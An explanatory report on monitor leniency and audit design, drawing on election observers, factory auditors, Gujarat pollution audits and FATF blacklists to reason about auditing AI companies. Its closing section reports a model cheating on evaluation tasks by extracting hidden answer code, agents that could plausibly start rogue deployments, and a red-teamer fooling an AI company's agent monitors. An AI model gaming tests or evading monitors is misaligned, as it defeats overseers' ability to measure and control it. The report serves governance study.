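Russia had a motive to supply lenient monitors. In the early 2000s, OSCE observers condemned several flawed elections in former Soviet states, and protests followed. Russia accused the OSCE of double standards, and in 2002 the CIS adopted its own framework for observing elections. A nominally independent group was founded in Nizhny Novgorod the same year, and its reports were almost identical to those of the CIS. Some regional organisations require or encourage their members to invite lenient monitors. A member government may host them because its neighbours expect it to, even if it has no plans to cheat.

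The study shows an association that may have other causes, since countries that trade heavily with Russia often have other things in common, such as a Soviet past and membership of the CIS. Bush and colleagues compared countries within the same region and accounted for wealth and level of democracy, but they did not isolate what happened when a country's trade with Russia rose or fell. The result for regional organisations also became statistically uncertain in some models once they added the number of organisations a country shared with Russia. Ties to China did not predict low-quality monitors.

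In Hyde's data, governments with an unproven commitment to democracy were much more likely to have observers, but Bush and colleagues found no clear evidence that countries holding their first multiparty elections were more likely to host low-quality monitors. A government that invites a lenient group may be signalling to an autocratic ally rather than a democratic donor.

### Accepting observers and blunting their effect

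In the signalling model, a clean report from a monitor known to be lenient persuades nobody, but voters may not know which monitors are lenient. Low-quality groups often have official-sounding names and recruit former politicians. An earlier study by Bush and Prather found that observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, raised the credibility of a Tunisian election more than better-qualified observers from the European Union and the United States did. Tunisians thought the Arab League's observers were capable and unbiased.

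A lenient monitor can also help a government without convincing anyone. Bush and colleagues cite research by Morrison and others finding that protests after a flawed election were less likely when observers disagreed than when they were more uniformly critical. Disagreement may make it harder for opponents to rally around a single verdict. Observers may also disagree more often about elections with milder fraud, which would cause fewer protests anyway.

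Milanese and colleagues (2026) call this wider strategy "neutralization". A government that uses it accepts election observation without disputing its purpose. It invites many missions, restricts what some of them can see, attacks the critical ones as biased and keeps its procedures obscure. As a result, no single conclusion about the election prevails. Milanese and colleagues developed the idea from theory and a review of elections in several regions, so their work describes how the strategy operates but does not measure how often governments use it or how well it works.

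AI companies could do something similar by commissioning several narrow audits and publicising the most favourable. They can also borrow a critic's method, much as GUAM invoked the OSCE's standards. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which advertised that it was "100% accurate" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Clearview did not address in this claim the legal disputes over how it had obtained photographs of faces.

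### What changes a factory auditor's report

Large clothing, electronics and toy brands hire auditors to check conditions in their suppliers' factories. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what makes auditors report more or fewer problems. One of the world's largest factory auditing companies gave them its records on condition of anonymity. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The researchers counted only violations that auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages and blocked fire exits. The average audit reported 6.5 of these violations.

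They compared audits of the same factory with one another, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as its industry. Other things being equal, they found these differences:

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |
| An auditor on the team has inspected the factory before | 4% fewer (about 0.3) |
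| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Experience also helped, although each extra year added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, so training in specific skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, seems more useful than general education.

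These figures measure leniency only if factory conditions did not vary with who did the inspecting or who paid for it. Short and colleagues had some grounds for assuming this. The auditing company told them that it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. Brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. But a brand that came to trust an improving factory might have asked it to start paying for its own audits. Those audits would then have found fewer violations because conditions had improved, even if the auditors were no more lenient. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning how auditors are paid.

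Brands usually chose which factories to audit, so a factory that paid for its audit could not necessarily replace the auditor. The study is therefore better evidence about payment than about auditor shopping, which may be why the 8 percent effect seems small given how much critics worry about auditors who depend on the companies they inspect. An AI company that both pays its auditor and decides whether to rehire it has more influence than most of these factories had.

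Reported violations also fell as a factory went through more audits. The second audit found 0.9 fewer than the first, and the fourth found 2.8 fewer. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them, and the records don't show which. The smaller effect of returning auditors is easier to interpret because Short and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier audits. Returning auditors may recheck what they noticed last time or become friendly with the managers. Auditors of AI systems have a stronger reason to return than factory auditors, because they need time to understand a company's systems. A company could keep some of the same people and add a newcomer to each audit, although Short and colleagues did not test this.

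### How FATF reviews and lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews governments and publicly penalizes those that do badly. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, and it now has 39 members. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow its standards, although they had little part in writing them. According to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), those standards consist of 40 recommendations (on matters such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions) and 11 "immediate outcomes" that measure whether a country's system works in practice.

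In a "mutual evaluation", officials from other countries examine a government's laws, visit the country and rate how well it complies with each recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing. It then has time to improve before FATF decides whether to name it publicly.

Most listed countries go on the "grey list", which FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes as countries working with FATF to correct serious weaknesses. The "blacklist" is for countries FATF considers higher risk. By 2020, FATF had called for countermeasures against only two countries, Iran and North Korea.

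FATF did not originally plan to list countries publicly, and in its early years members could not agree even to publish a list of countries with good systems. In 2000 they began listing countries with bad systems. They named 24 within two years, then suspended the process in 2006 after strong criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The present system dates from 2010.

### Does listing change national laws?

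The political scientist Julia Morse compared how often listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them in 2015. In a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center, Morse estimated that almost all listed countries adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted ones. She also said listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one.

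The two estimates look inconsistent, since 100 percent is only four times 25 percent. They fit together if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption at any given moment. After 60 months, 75 percent of unlisted countries still have no strong law. At eight times the rate, the share of listed countries that had adopted one would be:

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

Selection is a concern because FATF listed these countries for having weak laws. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, while about 20 percent of the never-listed ones did, so the listed countries had more room to improve. But they also overtook countries such as Germany and Brazil, which were slower to pass comprehensive laws. A country also usually had to fix its law to get off the list. Listing therefore probably had some effect on legislation, but the size of the effect is less certain, since governments on the grey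 list had also promised to reform and some might have done so anyway.

### Does listing hurt financially?

Morse argues that banks do the enforcing. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and a FATF listing is a convenient sign of risk. Banks then delay payments to listed countries, charge more or stop doing business there. Local banks suffer and press their government to reform. As evidence, Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that international banks moved money away from listed countries.

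Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) repeated part of that analysis in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*. Morse's statistical model had dropped every observation that was missing a control variable, which cut the sample from 3,288 observations to 656 and from 47 listed countries to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, the effect on bank lending and deposits was indistinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on investment in foreign shares and bonds. The main weakness of their test is that they had to leave out the control variables to include every country. But leaving out those variables had barely changed Morse's result in her smaller sample, so the choice of countries seems to explain most of the difference.

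A more recent study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found clearer harm from grey-listing. A comparison of money flows before and after listing, adjusted for a large number of economic conditions, showed inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A test for a sudden change on the date FATF published its decision showed a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percent. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what it had lost.

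The second method assumes that nothing else affecting those flows changed at the same time. Banks can also anticipate a listing, because the review takes many months, so some of the damage may occur before publication, and this method would miss it. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated only the additional effect of the formal listing. They found it mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, which may help explain why studies with different samples disagree.

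Together, these studies suggest that the financial penalty is real for some countries and small or absent for others. Fear of a penalty could still change laws everywhere. A finance minister who has read that grey-listing will drive away foreign banks may push a law through parliament before finding out whether it does. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that people still believe in the lists' financial effects partly because they have not updated their assumptions.

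The penalty also harms people who had no say. Morse describes Caribbean countries where only one international bank still does business with local banks, down from four or five, partly because money-laundering checks are expensive. Vanuatu and Nauru each lost all such links for a time. Foreign buyers that refuse unaudited AI products could similarly harm small developers that are safe but cannot afford an audit.

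### Laws on paper

A country can outlaw money laundering without its banks obeying the law. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) notes that FATF rates 96 percent of countries as compliant or largely compliant with its recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed staff helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, another leak, revealed banks and law firms doing business with corrupt officials and organised criminals. Researchers who posed as customers found that banks often failed to screen them properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

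Leaks are a biased sample because they come from wherever somebody decided to copy the files. They can show that serious failures exist in countries with good ratings, but not how common those failures are. Researchers who approach many banks with the same request can estimate a failure rate, at least for that kind of request.

FATF has tried to close the gap by rating results separately from laws. Its fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, focuses more on whether systems work. This is harder to judge, since nobody has a reliable figure for how much money criminals launder. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse reports fewer of them after countries adopt strong laws against terrorist financing. She warns that governments may pass such laws when they are already worried about terrorism and taking other steps to prevent it.

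AI auditing may have the same problem. A regulator can easily check whether a company hired an auditor and filed a report, but checking whether the audit would have found a dangerous model is much harder, particularly if no accident has happened yet.

### How monitoring can spread while its quality falls

The earlier example of 100 AI companies, of which 60 keep their promises and 40 cheat, shows how a monitoring norm can lose its value even if no company refuses an audit. If strict auditors, who detect a cheat with probability 0.8, inspect every company, 88 percent of the companies with clean reports are honest. If half of the cheats switch to lenient auditors with a detection probability of 0.1, and readers cannot tell the auditors apart, the honest share drops to 73 percent. If all the cheats switch, it drops to 62.5 percent, barely above the 60 percent readers would have assumed without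 audits.

Election observation has moved some way in this direction, as new groups with lower standards joined the strict observers, who remained and did not necessarily become more lenient. This differs from capture, in which a once-strict monitor gradually comes to favour the interests of those it inspects, as the returning factory auditors may have done. Rotating staff could help prevent capture but would not correct an organisation that was lenient from the start.

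More competition can sometimes raise quality. When several high-quality observers attended the same elections in earlier years, they competed to improve their methods, according to research by Hyde that Bush and colleagues cite. Their readers presumably valued accuracy and could recognise it. Readers of AI audits would also need a way to recognise accuracy, and an auditor's track record could provide one. Kelley's test of whether a monitor criticises at least half of the seriously flawed elections it observes would work for AI auditors too, if someone else had also examined the same systems and published the results.

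## Field experiments on observers and auditors

Researchers can avoid the selection problem if monitors are assigned by lottery, or something close to one. Several election studies and a trial with pollution auditors in India have used this method.

### What random assignment adds

In the earlier example, the 50 AI companies that invited auditors were already more careful than the 50 that did not. If the 50 to audit had been chosen at random, the two groups would, on average, have been equally careful beforehand. Any later difference between them would then reflect the effect of the audits plus chance.

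The standard error measures the luck. Without audits, 28 of the 100 companies would have had a serious failure. Suppose audits reduce the rate from 28 to 22 percent in the randomly chosen half. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 50 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 50) ≈ 0.086

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors (here about 17 points) of the truth, so a real improvement of 6 points could look like no improvement or like harm. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 415 companies in each group, far more than the number of frontier AI developers. Elections are easier to study because a single country has thousands of polling stations.

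### Armenia and Indonesia

President Robert Kocharian of Armenia ran for re-election in February 2003, and the OSCE sent 233 observers. They saw ballot stuffing, vote buying and people voting more than once. Hyde used their visits as a natural experiment, meaning that observers were assigned to polling stations in a way that was close to random, although no researcher had arranged it. OSCE staff gave each team a list of stations, aiming only to cover the whole country and to keep teams from overlapping. The staff had no data on how people at each station were likely to vote. Because the teams had lists to follow, they were less able to choose stations where they expected trouble or stations near their hotels.

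The observers visited 748 of 1,764 stations. Kocharian averaged 54.2 percent of the vote at the stations they did not visit and 5.9 points less at those they did, with a standard error of 1 point. Officially he won 49.5 percent nationally, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round. If observers reduced his share by 5.9 points at 42 percent of stations, and the stations were of equal size, they reduced his national share by about 2.5 points, which may have been enough to force the runoff.

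In the second round, Kocharian did 2 points worse at stations with observers. He also did 4 points worse at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, perhaps because local officials expected the observers to return.

However, OSCE staff did not assign observers to stations truly at random. Observers reached 70 percent of stations in the capital and only about a quarter in one rural region. If Kocharian was less popular in the capital, he would have done worse at observed stations even if observers had prevented no fraud. When Hyde accounted for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from, the estimate stayed between 5.5 and 5.9 points.

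Hyde worked with the Carter Center to assign observers randomly in Indonesia's 2004 presidential election. Teams reached only 94 of the 414 villages on their lists, which made any effect harder to detect. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, did better where observers went, although she lost the election and few people had expected her to cheat. Hyde argues that this happened because officials followed the rules more closely when observers were there. A change in the vote is therefore good evidence of fraud only if other evidence, such as the eyewitness reports from Armenia, shows who was cheating.

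### Ghana: irregularities that moved

A party that sees an observer at one place may cheat at another. In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln designed an experiment to detect this during voter registration for Ghana's 2008 election. The electoral commission had expected 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some were replacing lost cards, but the two main parties also accused each other of busing in supporters to register illegally.

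The experiment covered 868 electoral areas in 39 constituencies. The researchers grouped constituencies with similar results in the previous election, then randomly chose 13 to receive observers and 26 to receive none. In those 13 constituencies, they randomly chose 77 electoral areas, about a quarter of the total, for visits by a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups. Observers reached 65 of these and went to 24 others by mistake.

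The researchers then measured how much the number of registered voters had grown since 2004. Average growth was about 26 percent. A simple comparison found 1.6 points less growth in areas assigned an observer, with a standard error of 1.1, which could be chance. The picture became clearer when Ichino and Schündeln also counted the observed areas nearby:

| Type of electoral area | Growth compared with constituencies without observers |
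|---|---|
| Observed, with no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, with one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, with no observed area within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| Unobserved, with one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

An observer reduced registration growth by 3.5 percentage points in the area visited (standard error 1.7), but each observed area within 5 km of an area raised its growth by 2.7 points (standard error 0.8). Party agents apparently took some of their supporters to register in nearby areas instead. Observers also seem to have discouraged false registration across the whole constituency, by 4.1 points, though this estimate is less certain (standard error 2.4).

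A later survey gives little sign that observers instead made officials stricter with genuine voters. About 60 percent of officials in areas with observers said that registrants had to show identification, compared with 56 percent elsewhere. The survey is only a rough check, though, because many of the officials who answered had not worked at the registration.

On balance, the observers still helped. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without the observers. Extending the scheme to the whole country would have prevented about 87,000 registrations, if the effects were the same everywhere. The presidential runoff was won by fewer than 50,000 votes.

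A second experiment, during Ghana's 2012 elections, found that how parties respond to observers depends on local politics. According to *Electoral fraud or violence*, observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. Party activists moved fraud to unobserved stations where one party dominated, but in competitive areas they moved violence, which takes less local organisation. *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary from EGAP, a network of researchers who run such experiments, concludes that observers reduced fraud overall but that displacement was very large in party strongholds.

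An AI company could similarly do its riskiest work on internal models, or in a subsidiary abroad, if auditors examine only the models it sells. Comparing audited with unaudited models would then overstate the audits' effect, because the unaudited models would have become more dangerous. The company would have fewer places to move this work if auditors could examine any part of it.

### Two results from one Russian election

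In Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, researchers worked with Citizen Observer, a Russian group that trained volunteers. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) reports that they randomly selected 156 of the city's 3,164 ordinary polling stations for the volunteers to watch. The reported vote share for the ruling party, United Russia, was 10.8 percentage points lower at these stations (standard error 1.1). In a summary on the research blog Election Updates, Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that the party's real share in Moscow was at least 11 percentage points below the official one. The estimate is a minimum because observers may have missed some fraud at the stations they watched.

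In a larger experiment during the same election, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016, *Election observer effects*) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities. They found only small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote, much smaller than those in the Moscow experiment. Both results may be correct. Officials in Moscow may have relied on ballot stuffing, which observers can discourage, while officials elsewhere may have cheated less or used methods that an observer in the room would not interrupt. The Moscow figure is therefore a poor guide to how well observers work elsewhere, even in Russia.

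Golos, another Russian observer group, sent about 2,000 paid monitors to some 4,000 polling stations. Democracy International's *Golos Impact Evaluation* (2013) found that United Russia did worse at these stations than at others in the same neighbourhood, but found little evidence that the monitors had prevented ballot stuffing. Because Golos did not choose the stations by lottery, the difference could mean that the monitors reduced some other kind of fraud or that they went to places where the party was less popular.

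### How polluters in Gujarat chose their auditors

Unlike election observers, who usually don't depend on the host for their income, many auditors are paid by the organizations they audit. The best experimental evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state's pollution regulator.

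The court had added several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke an auditor's certification for a false report and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

These rules did little to make the reports honest. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

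In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat the auditors' measurements to check them. The legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) and only 7 percent as above it. The engineers found 19 percent just below and 59 percent above. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

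### The four parts of the reform

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants by lottery to follow the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants under the new rules, giving more plants to audit firms with more teams. These plants could no longer replace an honest auditor with a more lenient one, and a reputation for leniency no longer brought auditors business.

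A central pool, not the plants, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the trial did not test whether industry or government would pay for a permanent scheme.

Auditors also knew that someone might check their work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for these plants, because the rules assigned the colleges to a different class of plant.

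In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

error = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / standard deviation of engineers' readings

They averaged the errors for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two. An auditor whose readings matched the engineers' exactly would score 0. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

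Duflo and colleagues expected higher pay, checks and random assignment to depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher pay and still invent readings if nobody checked them. Checks would achieve less if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor paid less than the measurements cost would still have a reason to skip them.

### More honest reports, and somewhat less pollution

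The reform removed most of the false reporting:

| Outcome | Under the old rules | Change under the reform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as legal | 28.8% | −23.4 points | 3.9 |
| Readings falsely reported as just below the limit | 27.0% | −18.5 points | 3.4 |
| Plants' actual readings within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | 2.7 |
| Actual pollution, all types | | −0.21 standard deviations | 0.10 |
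| Actual water pollution | | −0.30 standard deviations | 0.16 |
| Actual air pollution | | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.06 |

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so better auditors do not explain the change. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it directly. This is strong evidence that the auditors already knew how to do the job and that the old system gave them reasons not to do it.

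The effect is also far larger than the 8 percent drop in reported violations that Short and colleagues found when factories paid for their own audits. But those factories usually could not choose their auditor, and the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid.

The trial cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The best clue comes from the bonuses for accuracy, which began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, while reported pollution at the other plants barely changed. That suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful. But the bonuses started at all the reform plants at the same time, so something else that season could have caused the jump.

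Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. For scale, one common measure of organic waste in water had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of about 200. If it fell by the average amount for water pollution, it fell by about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reports. Part of the reduction in pollution reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the overall reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

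Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and few plants moved from illegal to legal levels, probably because an honest report was likely to bring severe action from the regulator only when pollution was extreme. In over 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, the regulator cut off the plant's utilities or warned that it would close the plant unless the violation was fixed. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest audits of AI companies might likewise change little if nobody acts on the findings.

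Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the results could fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What a repeat check can catch

The Gujarat reform depended on measuring the same thing twice, which some AI audits would also allow. If an auditor reports that Corvane's model refused 97 percent of a list of dangerous requests, another laboratory can send the same list to the same version of the model and recount the people with access to the weights. Raji and colleagues argue that AI auditors, too, need to be selected and paid independently of the companies they audit, and back-checks could show whether such rules were working.

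Other conclusions can't be checked against a second reading. If the auditor decides that Corvane's model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, a second auditor using the same tests would probably agree, even if the tests missed the most dangerous abilities. A back-check can expose invented results, but not a mistake that both auditors make.

Paying auditors to match a second team's findings could even do harm in such cases. A Gujarat auditor who reported more pollution than the engineers found was probably wrong. But an AI auditor who reports a danger that the second team missed may have looked harder, and a bonus for matching would then penalise the better work. Such bonuses are safer when any competent auditor can verify the facts.

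### Experiments that start after consent

The Gujarat trial offers some evidence on whether strict audits drive participants away. In each year, 70 percent of plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74 percent of the other plants in the first year and 64 percent in the second, and chance could explain both differences. Under the signalling model, cheats should avoid an auditor who is likely to catch them. The threat of closure probably led many plants to submit anyway, although some under both systems did not. Strict audits could drive away more AI companies where refusing carries little penalty.

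None of these trials tests how a monitoring norm begins or spreads between countries. Armenia, Indonesia and Ghana had already admitted observers, and a court had made audits compulsory in Gujarat 13 years before the trial there. The trials randomized only which stations or plants received closer scrutiny.

A lottery among countries would be far harder to run, because governments would have to let chance decide whether their companies faced audits. There are also fewer than 200 countries, and their governments influence one another. If one country adopted audits and its neighbour followed, the neighbour would no longer be a useful comparison. Ichino and Schündeln could handle a similar problem in Ghana because most effects faded within a few kilometres, but a government can copy an audit law from a distant country.

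## AI audits carried out so far: access, findings and limits

So far, AI companies have mostly admitted outsiders by private agreement, unlike the polluters in Gujarat, who were bound by a court order. Much of the public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause harm by acting on their own. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SecureBio measures whether models could help someone misuse biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transluce, another non-profit, studies how models behave. The British and American governments each have an institute that tests models.

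### What companies want from outsiders

Companies use outside assessors partly for their expertise, but the Frontier Model Forum also describes two uses closer to auditing. An assessor can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or checking the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. For example, a biology expert might check whether a test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. An assessor can also test the developer's claims with methods the developer didn't use, such as trying to break the model's safeguards.

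These checks miss some problems. Someone who reviews only a test's design will miss mistakes made in running it. Someone who reads only documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

The forum expects developers to decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, and to give them "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, but it also lets developers decide what is necessary, and assessors cannot request test results they do not know exist.

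### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR and SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version without trained refusals of dangerous requests (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

METR tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating:

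| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

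METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, which hosts may not demand under the election observers' 2005 Declaration. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have used that right if METR had found something much worse.

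SecureBio tested the same model's knowledge of biology. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous requests and suggested ways to get the best performance, but let SecureBio choose its methods. The model scored 68 percent on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship. Without the filters, it also found a way to get genetic sequences past a commercial screening program on most attempts, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused to try. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

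SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after the model's limited release, too late for the results to affect that release. The model answered 99 percent of harmless requests but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. An audit before release would need to test a model both with its filters off, to assess how dangerous it would be without protection, and with them on, because that is the version customers use.

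### Checking a company's own argument

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report using some unpublished material from Anthropic.

METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

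Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do such research by itself. A customer who saw only a one-line verdict that METR agreed with Anthropic might assume that Anthropic's risk assessment was sound.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published one review of the original and another covering the expected changes. In the updated review, METR (2026) noted that the report still depended heavily on evidence the public could not see, and said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. METR had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and warned then that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game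 the review.

### Inside four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how the companies themselves used those models. METR negotiated the agreements with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026).

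METR was concerned about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) run without human knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to become much more plausible within months.

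A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, according to METR's *Updates*. Acting as a misbehaving AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to do the same.

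These findings describe February and March 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October. METR prefers such regular assessments of a whole company to tests of a single model at release, which come too late to cover the model's earlier internal use.

### Flaws that government testers found

Outside testing by the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, led OpenAI to change a product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who exploited them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

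Companies have reason to welcome such work, because attackers might otherwise find the flaws first. They get no such benefit from an assessor who finds that they have broken a promise, so these cases are weak evidence that companies would welcome an audit of their conduct.

### How this work compares with an audit

The four METR and SecureBio engagements compared evidence with stated criteria to different degrees:

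| Engagement | Main evidence | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Model tests, the company's answers | Partly OpenAI's own danger threshold |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Model tests, experts' judgement | None for pass or fail; scores of human experts and other models for comparison |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | The company's argument and data | Whether the evidence supported the company's claim |
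| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, monitoring, company information | METR's own questions about risk |

The review of Anthropic's risk report comes closest to an audit, because METR checked a specific claim and explained where the support for it failed. But nobody in these four engagements went through a company's promises and reported which ones it had kept, as the imaginary auditor did with Corvane.

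The lack of agreed criteria also makes it hard to compare evaluators. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. If one evaluator calls a model safe and another does not, they may disagree about the model or have asked different questions.

### Which audits the public sees

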